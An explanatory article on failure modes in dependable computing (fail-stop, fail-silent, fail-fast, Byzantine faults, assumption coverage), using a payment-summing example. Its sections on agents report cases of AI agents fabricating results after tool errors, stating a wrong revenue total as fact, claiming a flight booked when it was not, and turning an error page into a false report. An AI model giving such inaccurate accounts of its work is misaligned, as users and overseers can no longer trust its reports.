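# Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast: how computing components should fail, and what that asks of AI agents

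## The terms: fault, error, failure, and the ways a component can stop

Fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast are terms from dependable computing, the engineering of computer systems that stay trustworthy while parts of them break. Each term names a failure mode, a limit on what a component may do after something inside it has gone wrong. Engineers specify these limits alongside normal operation because some part of a large system is nearly always broken, and designers of the other parts have to know what a broken one can send them. Much of the vocabulary dates from work on fault-tolerant processors in the early 1980s. It is now relevant to AI agents too, which often fail by producing a wrong result that looks right.

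For example, a small service might read the records of a shop's card payments every evening, add them up and send the total to an accounting program, which transfers that amount to the shop's owner. One evening there are three payments, of $120, $80 and $300, so the total should be $500. But a memory cell in the machine has gone bad and flips the bit worth 256 in the number 300, leaving 44. The sum comes to $244. How the service fails determines what the accounting program receives.

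| If the service is | The accounting program receives |
|---|---|
| Fail-stop | No total. It can find out that the service has halted, and another machine can read the saved records and finish the sum. |
| Fail-silent | No total and no notice. The service may be dead or only slow. |
| Fail-fast | A failure signal instead of a total, as soon as a check inside the service catches the bad number. |
| Fail-safe | Possibly the wrong total, but without serious harm, for instance because a clerk compares each transfer with the card company's figures before any money moves. |
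| Free to fail arbitrarily | Anything: $244, or $500 and then $244, or nothing. The owner's screen may meanwhile show some other total. |

Unlike the other terms, fail-safe means that the consequences of a failure are limited, whether or not the service stops. A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault because stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for an aircraft's flight controls but not for a program that totals payments.

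The behavior in the fail-fast row also depends on the service detecting the error. A test for negative or absurdly large amounts would let a $44 payment through, because that amount is ordinary. A checksum, a short number that the service computes from each record when saving it, would reveal the error because it would no longer match the record. Fail-stop and fail-silent designs also depend on detection, since no component can withhold a wrong total unless something detects that the total is wrong.

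### Fault, error and failure

Fault, error and failure are nearly interchangeable in everyday English, but dependability engineers give each a separate meaning. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined them in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), hoping the definitions could serve as a minimum consensus among several specialities. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, a wording that leaves room for disagreement about where the cause lies.

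In the payment service, the bad memory cell is the fault. It stays dormant until the service stores a payment in it. The 44 is an error, and so is the 244 after the addition. Both are latent as long as no check reports them. The failure occurs when $244 reaches the accounting program.

Many errors never cause a failure. The service might reload the record before summing, overwriting the 44, or keep a second copy of each amount and compare the two. Avižienis and colleagues point out that practically every system has some unplanned redundancy of this sort, and that it can stop an error just as well as deliberate redundancy.

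If the error does get out, the chain starts again one level up. The $244 is an external fault for the accounting program. It causes an error in that program's own figures, and then a failure when the owner receives $256 too little. A failure mode in effect describes whether this chain can continue outside the component, and in what form.

Correct service here means doing what the system is for, which can differ from its written specification. Suppose the specification doesn't cover refunds, and the service adds a $50 refund to the total as though it were a payment. The service complies with the specification but still fails. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people can therefore disagree about whether something is a failure, and that they sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

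### Sorting failures

The 2004 taxonomy classifies a failure from four viewpoints, and any real failure has a place in each of them.

One way to classify failures is by what has gone wrong with the delivered service. In a content failure the information is wrong, as with $244. In a timing failure it comes too early or too late. A correct $500 is no use to the accounting program if it arrives after the transfer has gone out. When content and timing are both wrong, the failure is either a halt or erratic. In a halt, the output stops changing and users can no longer perceive any activity. The taxonomy counts a stuck output as a halt, as well as the more familiar case of silence, in which no messages are sent at all. If the owner's screen shows yesterday's $410 all evening, the service has halted. Erratic service continues but makes no sense, for instance as a stream of ever-changing totals.

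Failures also differ in detectability. A failure is signalled if the system detects the loss of service and warns its users, and unsignalled otherwise. The detecting mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. Stopping and warning are separate, so the payment service can halt without warning anyone, or send $244 with a flag marking the figure as unreliable.

A failure can be consistent or inconsistent only when there are two or more users. If the accounting program and the owner's screen both get $244, the failure is consistent. If the program gets $244 and the screen shows $500, the failure is inconsistent, which engineers also call Byzantine. In this second case one user is getting correct service, but the two can't tell which one by comparing their figures.

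Finally, failures range in severity from minor to catastrophic. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. Each application sets its own levels between these, usually with a maximum acceptable probability for each. Severity is judged by the length of an outage where availability matters, by the danger to human life where safety matters, and by the extent of the damage to data where integrity matters. A flipped bit that leaves an owner $256 short for a day causes a minor failure, but the same flipped bit in a program that calculates drug doses could kill someone.

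Avižienis and colleagues use these distinctions to define a fail-controlled system, one that fails only in the modes its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent. A fail-silent system falls silent when it fails, a fail-passive system gets stuck, and a fail-safe system has only minor failures. The phrase "to an acceptable extent" recurs in these definitions, so each label is a matter of degree. For example, a service counts as fail-silent if it sends wrong totals rarely enough for its purpose. A manufacturer that uses the label without giving a figure for "rarely enough" has not committed to much.

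### Fail-stop and fail-fast in the original papers

The older definition of fail-stop is stricter. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of that failure become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, spelled this out as three properties:

- Halt on failure: the processor halts rather than make an erroneous change of state that other processors would see.
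- Failure status: every processor is able to detect that another one has failed, and so has halted.
- Stable storage: part of a processor's storage survives every failure unchanged, and all processors can go on reading it. The rest, the volatile storage, is private and disappears with the failure.

If the machine only halts, the $244 never reaches the accounting program, but the owner gets nothing. A second machine can take over only if it can detect that the first has stopped. Otherwise both may send a total, and the owner may get the money twice. The second machine also needs the payment records and any subtotal the first had reached, which it reads from stable storage. Because stable storage is likely to be slow, the program should write to it seldom, yet often enough that another machine can continue from what is there. An application that needs N processors survives f failures if it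 has N + f fail-stop processors.

The halting property restricts only what others can see. A wrong 44 may stay in volatile memory for hours without violating the property, provided the service halts before any consequence of the 44 becomes visible outside it.

Schneider wrote that real processors have none of the three properties and that most are not even good approximations. Most protocols for fault-tolerant systems at the time nevertheless assumed fail-stop processors or their equivalent. No finite amount of hardware can fully meet the definition, because enough simultaneous failures will disable every part that detects errors. Engineers can instead build a group of processors that compare results and behave like one fail-stop processor up to a chosen number of failures.

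Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, used the term fail-fast. In the Tandem report *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) defined it for software processes, which should either function correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating. For hardware modules, Gray gave a shorter definition, citing Schlichting, in which the module either works properly or stops. This version leaves out the signal, which appears as a separate design rule, so the term does not always include a signal even within one paper.

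Fail-fast adds speed. Gray equates the term with a short delay between a fault and its detection. A payment service that checks each record as it reads it stops at the third payment, before adding the bad amount to any sum. A service that checks only the final total has already spread the error to its subtotals, and perhaps its logs, by the time it runs the check. Gray's definition doesn't cover storage that survives a failure. Tandem's machines provided that through other mechanisms, chiefly transactions, which let a system undo half-finished work.

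### Where the same word means different things

These differences are easy to overlook, partly because the writers themselves treated the terms as equivalent. Schneider took Tandem's fail-fast modules to be fail-stop modules under another name. The 2004 taxonomy makes "fail-stop" a synonym of "fail-halt", meaning a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halting failures. This definition leaves out failure status and stable storage.

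Suppose the payment service halts at six in the evening, sends no signal and loses its subtotal. It is fail-stop by the 2004 definition but not by Schneider's 1984 one. The difference matters to a designer who wants a second machine to take over, because that machine would have no signal to start and no subtotal to continue from. Anyone who reads "fail-stop" in a specification should therefore ask how other components detect the halt and which data survive it. Schneider's sense is the better one to keep, because "fail-silent" already describes a component that just stops sending output.

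The terms "fail-silent" and "silent failure" are a worse source of confusion. A fail-silent component delivers correct output or none. In the 2004 taxonomy, "silent failure" meant much the same thing, no service at all, but recent writing uses it for nearly the opposite, wrong service with no warning. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) applies it to AI agents that state a wrong answer as fact. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) counts any failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. In the older vocabulary, the typical silent failure in this newer sense is an unsignalled content failure. When a fail-silent payment service fails, it sends nothing, whereas a silent failure in the newer sense could make the same service send the wrong amount, $244, with no warning. When the hardware or storage is to blame, as with the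 flipped bit, engineers call this silent data corruption.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

An agent is a language model (a program that takes in and produces text) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is the model's structured request for an action, such as a database query. The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It runs each tool call, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again until the task ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some products use "harness" more broadly, for everything except the model.

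An ordinary program often crashes on a bad value because some later instruction cannot handle it. In an agent, the next step is for the model to read more text, and it can continue from almost any text. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 255 bug reports from four agent projects, all of problems triggered by a particular model response. The largest group, 108, were silent errors, in which the agent appeared to run normally and nothing alerted the user. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the harness checking the form of the model's output, so that fluent, well-formed text passes whatever its content. Of 67 cases in which the model ignored its instructions, 54 were silent errors.

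Of the 71 crashes, 40 came from problems of form, either output that broke the expected template or tool arguments that the harness could not handle. The true share of silent errors is probably higher than the counted share, since users can report only the failures they notice.

Even when a tool stops with an error, the model tends to receive that error as more text. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, the software catches nearly every exception that a tool raises and turns it into an ordinary successful reply with an error flag, according to the developer documentation page *Errors*. The model reads the message and carries on. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that this is deliberate, because a model that can read what was wrong with its request can correct it and try again without human help. But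 it also means that after a tool has stopped properly, the model decides what to do next, and it may carry on regardless.

Often there is no error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes replies from web services that are well formed and carry the status code for success but contain a wrong number. Kaynar and colleagues describe a case much like the payment example. A truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. The tool's unsignalled content failure was an external fault for the agent, and it led to the agent's own unsignalled content failure. If the agent had replied that the data were incomplete, that would have been an honest failure, from which the reader could still recover.

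An agent can also be wrong about its own actions. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If it doesn't, the agent has reported a false success.

Wu proposes the name "fail-plausible" for a related kind of failure, in which the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In one incident, a logging bug saved a web server's error page into a cache. The model that read the cache wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at the company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Only four of the 22 documented incidents were of this type, and all 22 came from one personal-assistant system with one human operator, so they don't show how common the pattern is elsewhere. In the 2004 taxonomy, the digest would count as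 an unsignalled content failure. The new name draws attention to what happened to the error message, which the model used as material for its analysis.

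## Choosing which failure mode to require of a component

If the designer of the accounting program can assume that the payment service sends either the right total or nothing, the program can act on any total it receives. If the service may send anything, the program needs a way to check each total, or several payment services whose totals it can compare. Restricting how a component may fail therefore moves work from the people who use it to the people who build it. The users benefit only if the component keeps to the restriction, and no component always does.

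### From crash to arbitrary failure

Engineers commonly rank four assumptions by how much they allow a failed component to do.

- Crash: the component stops and sends nothing more.
- Omission: the component sometimes fails to reply, but every reply it does send is correct and on time.
- Timing: the replies are correct, but some come too early or too late.
- Arbitrary: the component may do anything, including sending wrong content.

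Each assumption allows all the failures that the ones above it allow. A crash is the omission of every reply from some moment on, and an omitted reply is one that is infinitely late. An assumption is stronger when it allows fewer kinds of failure, so crash is the strongest of the four and arbitrary failure the weakest. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, adds an assumption slightly stronger than arbitrary failure, under which a faulty machine may send any content but can't pass it off as another machine's message.

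A strong assumption about how a service can fail makes the program that uses it simpler. Suppose the accounting program requests Monday's total, gets no reply, stops waiting and later requests Tuesday's. If the service can only omit replies, the next total to arrive must be Tuesday's. If the service can also be late, Monday's total may arrive first, and the program will treat it as Tuesday's unless it numbers its requests and discards replies to old ones. If the content may be wrong too, numbering isn't enough, and the program needs a second source for the figure.

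A crash doesn't fit the ranking if the service restarts with its memory wiped. The service may then send Monday's total a second time, which no omission or delay would produce. A specification that allows crashes should therefore define what the component remembers afterwards.

### How many machines each assumption requires

The assumed failure mode also determines how many machines a designer needs. By the N + f rule for fail-stop machines, a job that one machine can do needs f + 1 machines to survive f failures. If failures can be arbitrary, any single reply may be wrong, so the correct replies have to outvote the wrong ones. Outvoting f wrong replies takes f + 1 correct ones, for a total of 2f + 1 machines. Schneider gives that number on the condition that receivers can authenticate who sent each message. Without authentication, the number rises to 3f + 1.

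The extra f machines are needed because a vote is useful only if the sound machines all start from the same data, and a faulty source may give each of them different data. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, with unsigned messages, no scheme can guarantee agreement on the input among three machines if one is faulty.

Their argument also applies to the payments. Suppose one of three machines, the reader, reads the records and sends each payment to the other two, B and C, which then compare what they received. B receives $300 from the reader, but C reports receiving $44. Either the reader is faulty and sent two different amounts, or C is faulty and is misreporting. B can't tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If the reader is sound, B must use the reader's figure, so B must use $300 whenever it receives these messages.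 If C did receive $44, it must use $44 by the same reasoning. So when the reader is faulty and sends both amounts, two sound machines add different amounts.

Adding a fourth machine, D, solves this problem. If the reader is sound and C is faulty, B now has $300 from the reader, $300 by way of D and $44 by way of C, so the majority is right. If the reader is faulty and sends three different amounts, B, C and D are all sound. After exchanging what they received, they hold the same three figures and apply the same rule, so they agree, though possibly on a wrong figure. For larger numbers of faults, Lamport and colleagues argue by contradiction. If 3f machines could cope with f faulty ones, three machines could each simulate f of them and so cope with one faulty machine, which is impossible.

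Signatures also remove the ambiguity. If the reader signs every amount, C cannot invent the $44, and if B sees both amounts under the reader's signature, it knows the reader is at fault. With signed messages, the working machines can agree on the input however many of the others are faulty. The system still needs 2f + 1 machines, because correct outputs must outnumber wrong ones in the vote.

These counts also depend on timing. The f + 1 for fail-stop machines holds only if the other machines can tell a halted machine from a slow one. Lamport and colleagues point out that a receiver can conclude something from silence only when messages have a known maximum delay and the clocks of sender and receiver agree to within a known error. Without these limits, two payment machines can each mistake the other's slowness for a halt, and both act. The usual remedy is to add a third machine and let a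 machine act only with the agreement of a majority, since any two majorities out of three share a member.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) collects the known limits. Where delays have a dependable bound, N machines can reach agreement despite N − 1 crashes. Where the bound holds only some of the time, they can tolerate crashes in fewer than half the machines and arbitrary failures in fewer than a third. In machines needed to survive f failures, that comes to:

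| A failed machine may | Delays always bounded | Delays bounded only some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only stop | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Do anything, but not forge signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Do anything | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

GUARDS, a late-1990s architecture for computers in spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, offered this choice within a single product. Powell lists its configurations with the failures each one assumes. With four units, one could fail arbitrarily, and with three, one could do so if messages carried a keyed checksum for authentication. With two, both had to be self-checking units that fail only by crashing. Each is the smallest number of units that survives one such failure when delays are bounded, and GUARDS gave its units private communication channels to justify assuming bounded delays.

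### When the assumption is false

Two machines are cheaper than four, but a designer who buys two is relying on an assumption about how they fail. In 1992 Powell proposed assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption holds in the real system. For a failure mode, it is the probability that a component that fails does so in the assumed way. A proof that a design works under an assumption gives no guarantee when the assumption is false. Coverage therefore sets an upper bound on the dependability a designer can claim, except for cases where the design happens to work even though the assumption is false.

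A weaker assumption never has lower coverage than a stronger one that implies it. The assumption of arbitrary failure rules nothing out, so its coverage is 1. But the design also assumes that at most f machines fail, and a design with more machines has more that can fail. Powell concludes that permissive models have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

Suppose each payment machine fails on a given evening with probability p = 0.001, independently of the others. Its maker describes it as fail-silent with coverage c = 0.99, meaning that one failure in a hundred produces a wrong total. A single machine then sends nothing on that evening with probability 0.00099 and sends a wrong total with probability 0.00001.

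Now let two such machines run side by side, with the accounting program using whatever total it receives. The pair fails if either machine sends a wrong total or if both are silent:

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))² + (pc)² ≈ 0.000021

Three machines with a perfect voter need no assumption about how a machine fails. They fail only when at least two machines do:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

The pair fails seven times as often. Nearly all its failures are wrong totals, which have a probability of about 0.00002, while the probability that both machines are silent is only about 0.000001. Adding the second machine makes a missing total a thousand times rarer but a wrong total twice as likely, because either machine might send one. An owner who would rather wait a day than receive the wrong amount is better off with the single machine.

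We can find the break-even point by comparing the pair with a trio made by adding a third machine and a voter. Both designs work if both original machines work, and both fail if both original machines fail. The designs differ only when exactly one of the original machines has failed. The pair then fails if that machine was not silent, which has probability 1 − c, and the trio fails if the third machine has also failed, which has probability p. So the pair is better only when c is greater than 1 − p, here 0.999.

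| Coverage c | Pair: failures per million evenings | Three machines with a voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 201 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 0.999 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9999 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The more reliable the machines are, the higher the coverage has to be. At p = 0.0001, the pair needs c above 0.9999, because the third machine is so rarely broken that only almost perfect coverage can replace it.

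Powell plotted a similar comparison between crash-only units and the full 3f + 1 units that may fail arbitrarily. His units fail once in five years on average and must survive a ten-hour mission, which makes p about 0.00023. Two crash-only units are more reliable than four arbitrary ones only if coverage exceeds about 0.9994. To survive two failures, three crash-only units are more reliable than seven arbitrary ones only if at most about six failures in ten million are anything other than a clean crash. Adding crash-only units can also make a system less reliable, because every extra unit is another possible source of wrong output. At a coverage of 0.99, a system of three fails about 6.8 times in a million missions and a system of two about 4.6 times.

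Lamport and colleagues ended their paper by advising that designers who need extremely high reliability cannot assume that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. Their advice holds for the strictest requirements, because the coverage needed soon exceeds anything a designer could demonstrate. Designers of less demanding systems have more choice. If the shop owner can accept one failure in 10,000 evenings, the pair, at 0.000021, is good enough. If the limit is one in 100,000, the pair fails too often, but the three machines are good enough.

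The more cautious choice can also be less reliable. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often two widely used protocols for keeping replicas in agreement would work if each machine failed with probability 1%. Raft, which assumes crashes, was 99.97% safe and live on three machines, meaning that the replicas never disagreed and kept accepting work. PBFT, which allows arbitrary failures, was 99.94% safe and live on four machines. Each protocol survives one failure, but there are six ways for two of four machines to fail together and only three ways for two of three. If real failures were all crashes, choosing PBFT on four machines over Raft on three would therefore double the failure rate.

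Most real failures are crashes. Frank and colleagues cite an annual failure rate of 4% for ordinary server faults, and give a figure of about 0.01% for processors at Google that silently compute wrong results. If the two rates are comparable, one failure in 400 falls outside the crash assumption, which is a coverage of about 0.9975. This estimate is rough, because only the 4% is clearly a yearly rate. At that coverage, the pair in the payment example would fail about twice as often as the three machines.

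### Two numbers that are easy to get wrong

The calculation for three machines assumed that they fail independently. Frank and colleagues argue that they often don't, since faults cluster around software updates, sudden changes in load and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If one failure in a hundred came from a bug that hit every copy on the same evening, either design would fail 10 more times per million evenings. The three machines would go from 3 failures to 13, and the pair from 21 to 31. The voter would still be worth having, but the pair would fail only about 2.4 times as often as the three machines, rather than 7 times.

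Writing the copies separately helps less than one might expect. Experiment and theory have both shown that there is no basis for assuming that independently developed programs fail independently, although many engineers found this assumption reasonable (Popov and Strigini, 2010, *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*). Replicas built on language models have the same weakness. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* counts faulty machines, whereas *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers validators that follow the protocol correctly but may all approve the same invalid step because they share training data, prompts or model ancestry.

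The other doubtful number is the coverage, c. Popov and Strigini show that it depends on the faults in the component, the faults in the checker, and the inputs, although people often quote it as a property of the checking mechanism alone. The payment service's test for absurd amounts lets the $44 through but would catch a flipped bit that changed an amount by a billion dollars, so its coverage could be high on one machine and low on another whose memory fails differently. Engineers therefore need to measure coverage again for a new version of the software or a new customer with different payments, usually by injecting faults.

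Designers who estimate failure probabilities without measuring them tend to guess too low. Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer, complains in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk on critical embedded systems, that designers call a failure mode "not credible" when its probability is far greater than the requirements allow. This is a particular danger with fail-silent components, because a component that is silent in 99% of its failures behaves the same as one that is silent in 99.99% of them in nearly every failure anyone sees.

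### What to write down

A buyer can't do the arithmetic above if the specification contains only the word "fail-silent". The buyer needs to know which failure modes the maker allows and how often each may occur, with separate rates for no answer and for a wrong one, because reducing one can increase the other. In Frank and colleagues' calculations, going from four PBFT machines to five made disagreement between replicas at least 42 times rarer but a loss of progress 1.67 times more likely. A single reliability figure would hide this tradeoff. The specification should also include who learns of a failure, and by when.

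For the payment service, the entries might be:

| Entry | Payment service |
|---|---|
| Correct service | The right total by 8 p.m. |
| Allowed failure | No total at all. The same total must never go out twice, even after a restart. |
| Acceptable rates | No total on at most 1 evening in 1,000; a wrong total on at most 1 in 100,000. |
| Who is told | The accounting program and the operator on duty, by 8:05 p.m. The owner's screen shows that the total is missing, and does not go on showing yesterday's. |
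| Faults covered | Flipped bits in memory, power loss, a full disk. |
| Faults not covered | A bug in the adding program, which every copy would share. |

For an agent, one rate could limit the failures it reports and the other, set much lower, the failures it reports as successes. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, so "no answer" can't be its allowed failure, and the whole table would be different.

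Avižienis and colleagues also expect a dependability specification to name the expected classes of faults and the environment in which the system will run. They warn that the specification can itself contain faults, including requirements that are too strict without good reason. The requirements for AAS, the planned replacement for the US air traffic control system, at first allowed a complete outage of 3 seconds a year, and the new contract of 1994 relaxed this to 5 minutes. Requiring without good reason that a service "never sends a wrong total" would be the same kind of mistake. It would raise the cost of the service or, more likely, lead its maker to promise something nobody can test.

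Kopetz (2004) calls such a written list of assumed faults a fault hypothesis, and argues that without a precise one nobody can design the fault-tolerance mechanisms, estimate their coverage or certify the result. He also wants a plan in case the hypothesis turns out to be false, which he calls a never-give-up strategy. For the payment service, the clerk's check against the card company's figures could serve as this plan, even if it came only the next morning, because it would reveal the missing $256 whether or not anyone had thought of a flipped bit.

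## Detecting an error before it leaves the component

The payment service's specification allows it to omit a total but almost never to send a wrong one, so the service's coverage depends mainly on its checks. Engineers mostly rely on five kinds of check, each of which misses errors that another would catch: duplicated work, lockstep processors, error-correcting codes, end-to-end checksums, and range or invariant checks.

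### What each check catches and misses

The most general method is to do the work twice and compare. If one copy of the payment service gets $500 and another gets $244, at least one is wrong. Comparing two copies can't determine which, so the only safe response is to send nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that did this. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps on separate microprocessors and disconnected the system, after a preset delay, when the outputs differed by more than a threshold.

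The A310 needed the threshold because its two programs were not synchronized, so their outputs could differ slightly even when both were correct. An error smaller than the threshold goes undetected. Payment totals are whole numbers of cents, so the payment service can require an exact match.

Comparing two copies detects errors only in the work they do separately. If both copies read the third payment from the same bad memory cell, both get 44 and agree on $244. Each copy needs its own memory and should preferably read the original file itself. The comparator can fail too. If it gets stuck reporting "equal", nobody will notice until the copies disagree and the wrong total goes out.

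Lockstep processors apply the same method inside the hardware. Two processors execute the same instructions on the same clock cycle, and a circuit compares their outputs. The circuit can catch an error almost at once, and programmers don't have to change their programs. Tandem made its disk controllers fail-fast with pairs of lockstepped microprocessors, according to course slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Lockstep catches a processor that adds wrongly, a fault that operators of large data centres find in their machines. It misses errors in anything the two processors share, which often includes the memory and always includes the program. Strict lockstep is also hard to build with fast modern processors, which may do the same work on different clock cycles even when both are sound. Later machines in Tandem's NonStop line let ordinary processors run the same program at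 their own speeds and compared only the output bound for a disk or the network.

Error-detecting and error-correcting codes protect stored data by adding extra bits. The simplest code, parity, adds one bit that records whether the number of ones is even or odd. In binary, 300 has four ones, and the damaged value, 44, has three, so parity exposes the error. If the bit worth 4 flips as well, the value becomes 40, which has two ones, and parity doesn't detect the error. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any one flipped bit and to detect any two. With such memory, the payment service would read 300 and send the right total without stopping. Three flips in one word can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the memory changes the word to another wrong value. A code also can't detect a value that was already wrong when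 the processor stored it, such as 244 from a faulty addition.

Codes on memory, disks and network links each protect one stretch of the data's route, and data can change between stretches, for instance while a disk controller copies it. An end-to-end checksum covers the whole route. The card company computes it from the payment file, and the service recomputes it from the records to be added. A good 32-bit checksum lets random corruption through about once in four billion cases. It has to cover the whole file, because in the truncated read that Kaynar and colleagues describe, every row that arrived could have carried a valid checksum of its own. Even then, it won't catch an amount that was already wrong when the card company computed the checksum, and it won't catch yesterday's file unless the service also checks the date.

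Range and invariant checks use knowledge about the application, such as that no payment should be negative and that the day's total should match the one the card company reports. Programmers often write them as assertions in the code. These checks can catch a bug in the program itself, which the other methods can't do if every copy runs the same program.

How many errors a check catches depends on how tightly it constrains the answer. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites a 1985 trial on a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. After an important block of the program ran, a test checked its output. If the output failed, the system restored its earlier state and ran a differently written version of the block. This mechanism dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, about 74%.

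The table shows what the payment service would send after three different faults, if it had only the check in that row.

| Check | The bit worth 256 flips in memory | Half the records never arrive | The program adds refunds as payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, each with its own memory | Nothing | Wrong total | Wrong total |
| Lockstep processors sharing one memory | Wrong total | Wrong total | Wrong total |
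| Error-correcting memory | Right total | Wrong total | Wrong total |
| Checksum over the whole file, checked on the values being added | Nothing | Nothing | Wrong total |
| Range check on each amount | Wrong total | Wrong total | Wrong total |
| Comparison with the card company's total, net of refunds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The card company's total does best because it comes from a separate program with separate data. Many components have no such figure to compare with.

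### Schneider's k-fail-stop processor

Two copies and a comparator aren't enough to make a fail-stop processor, because the single comparator can itself fail, and other machines still need a way to read the saved data and detect a halt. Schneider's 1984 design solves these problems by replicating the storage and having the storage do the comparing. This produces a k-fail-stop processor, a group of ordinary processors that tolerates up to k failures.

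The design uses k + 1 copies of the program and 2k + 1 copies of the stable storage, each on its own processor within the group. For k = 1, that is two program copies and three storage copies. Messages must arrive uncorrupted, and the receiver must be able to authenticate the sender. In practice, checksums, retransmission and digital signatures meet these conditions only with high probability.

When the payment service is ready to save its total, the following happens:

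1. The program copies have synchronised clocks and run the same program, so the sound ones reach the write at the same clock time. Each stamps its write request with that time.
2. Each program copy sends its request to all the storage copies through a Byzantine agreement protocol. The protocol ensures that all sound storage copies receive the same request, even if a faulty program copy tries to send $500 to one and $244 to another.
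3. Each storage copy waits for a fixed time after the earliest request with a given stamp, long enough for the matching requests to arrive.
4. If it then holds exactly one write request from each of the k + 1 program copies, and all the requests are identical, it writes the value.
5. Otherwise it sets a variable called "failed" to true and tells the program copies to halt. From then on it accepts no more writes. A sound program copy halts when at least k + 1 storage copies tell it to, so k faulty storage copies can't shut it down on their own.
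6. Another machine that wants the total, or wants to know whether the service has failed, asks all the storage copies and uses the value that at least k + 1 of them return.

If a flipped bit makes one program copy compute $244, the two requests differ and neither total reaches storage. If one program copy has crashed, its request is missing, and again no total reaches storage. If one of the three storage copies breaks, the other two outvote it and the service continues.

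Agreement among k + 1 program copies is enough because at most k of them have failed. At least one copy is therefore sound, so if all the copies make the same request, that request is correct. The storage needs 2k + 1 copies because it has to keep working through k failures, whereas the program copies only have to make failures detectable.

The storage copies check nothing between writes, and they don't need to, because a wrong 44 in volatile memory can't harm other machines until some copy tries to write a value that depends on it. This holds only if the accounting program reads the total from stable storage and not directly from a program copy. The disadvantage is that a program copy that goes wrong or crashes remains undiscovered until the next write. If a service writes only at eight in the evening, it won't discover a failure at noon until then. Such a service is fail-stop but not fail-fast,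 because Gray's standard for fail-fast requires a short delay between fault and detection.

The guarantee covers at most k failures. With k = 1, two program copies that fail and produce the same wrong total will get it written, and two faulty storage copies can return any total. A larger k makes such errors less likely but cannot rule them out, so a real machine can only approximate fail-stop.

### What the construction costs

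By the rule for fail-stop machines, work that needs N processors takes N + k processors that are each k-fail-stop. If these share no hardware, each takes (k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 3k + 2 real processors. With k = 1, work that needs ten processors therefore takes 11 × 5 = 55 real ones. Schneider's paper gives the sum as 3k + 1, which would make the total 44, but the two parts add up to 3k + 2.

Most of these 55 processors would be nearly idle, since a well-designed program seldom writes to stable storage. One real processor can hold storage copies for several k-fail-stop processors. If it can hold S of them, the whole system takes

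(N + k)(k + 1) + ⌈(N + k)/S⌉(2k + 1)

real processors, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If three processors hold the storage for all 11, the system takes 22 + 3 = 25. Sharing doesn't weaken the guarantee. Even if all k failures hit the storage processors, k + 1 of the 2k + 1 are still working, and they serve everyone.

The alternative is to run every part of the application in 2k + 1 copies and vote on the output, which takes N(2k + 1) processors, or 30 here.

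| Design | Real processors | N = 10, k = 1 | N = 10, k = 2 | N = 3, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop, nothing shared | (N + k)(3k + 2) | 55 | 96 | 20 |
| Fail-stop, one set of storage processors | (N + k)(k + 1) + 2k + 1 | 25 | 41 | 11 |
| Full replication with voting | N(2k + 1) | 30 | 50 | 9 |

For k = 1, the shared fail-stop design needs fewer processors than voting only when N is at least 6. At N = 10, this also depends on how much storage work each processor can do. If each can serve only five k-fail-stop processors, the design needs 31 processors, one more than voting.

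With voting, programmers also don't have to divide the program's data between volatile and stable storage or write a recovery procedure, and work doesn't pause while it moves to another machine. In the fail-stop design, when one copy of the program goes wrong, all k + 1 processors running it halt, including the sound ones, because the comparison doesn't show which is at fault. Schneider proposes running diagnostics on the halted processors and returning those that pass to a common pool.

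Schneider thought that the design might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications. It is expensive because it assumes nothing about how a broken part behaves. Cheaper approximations, such as treating an ordinary disk as stable storage, rely on data about how parts usually fail, which brings back the problem of coverage.

### Copies that share a bug

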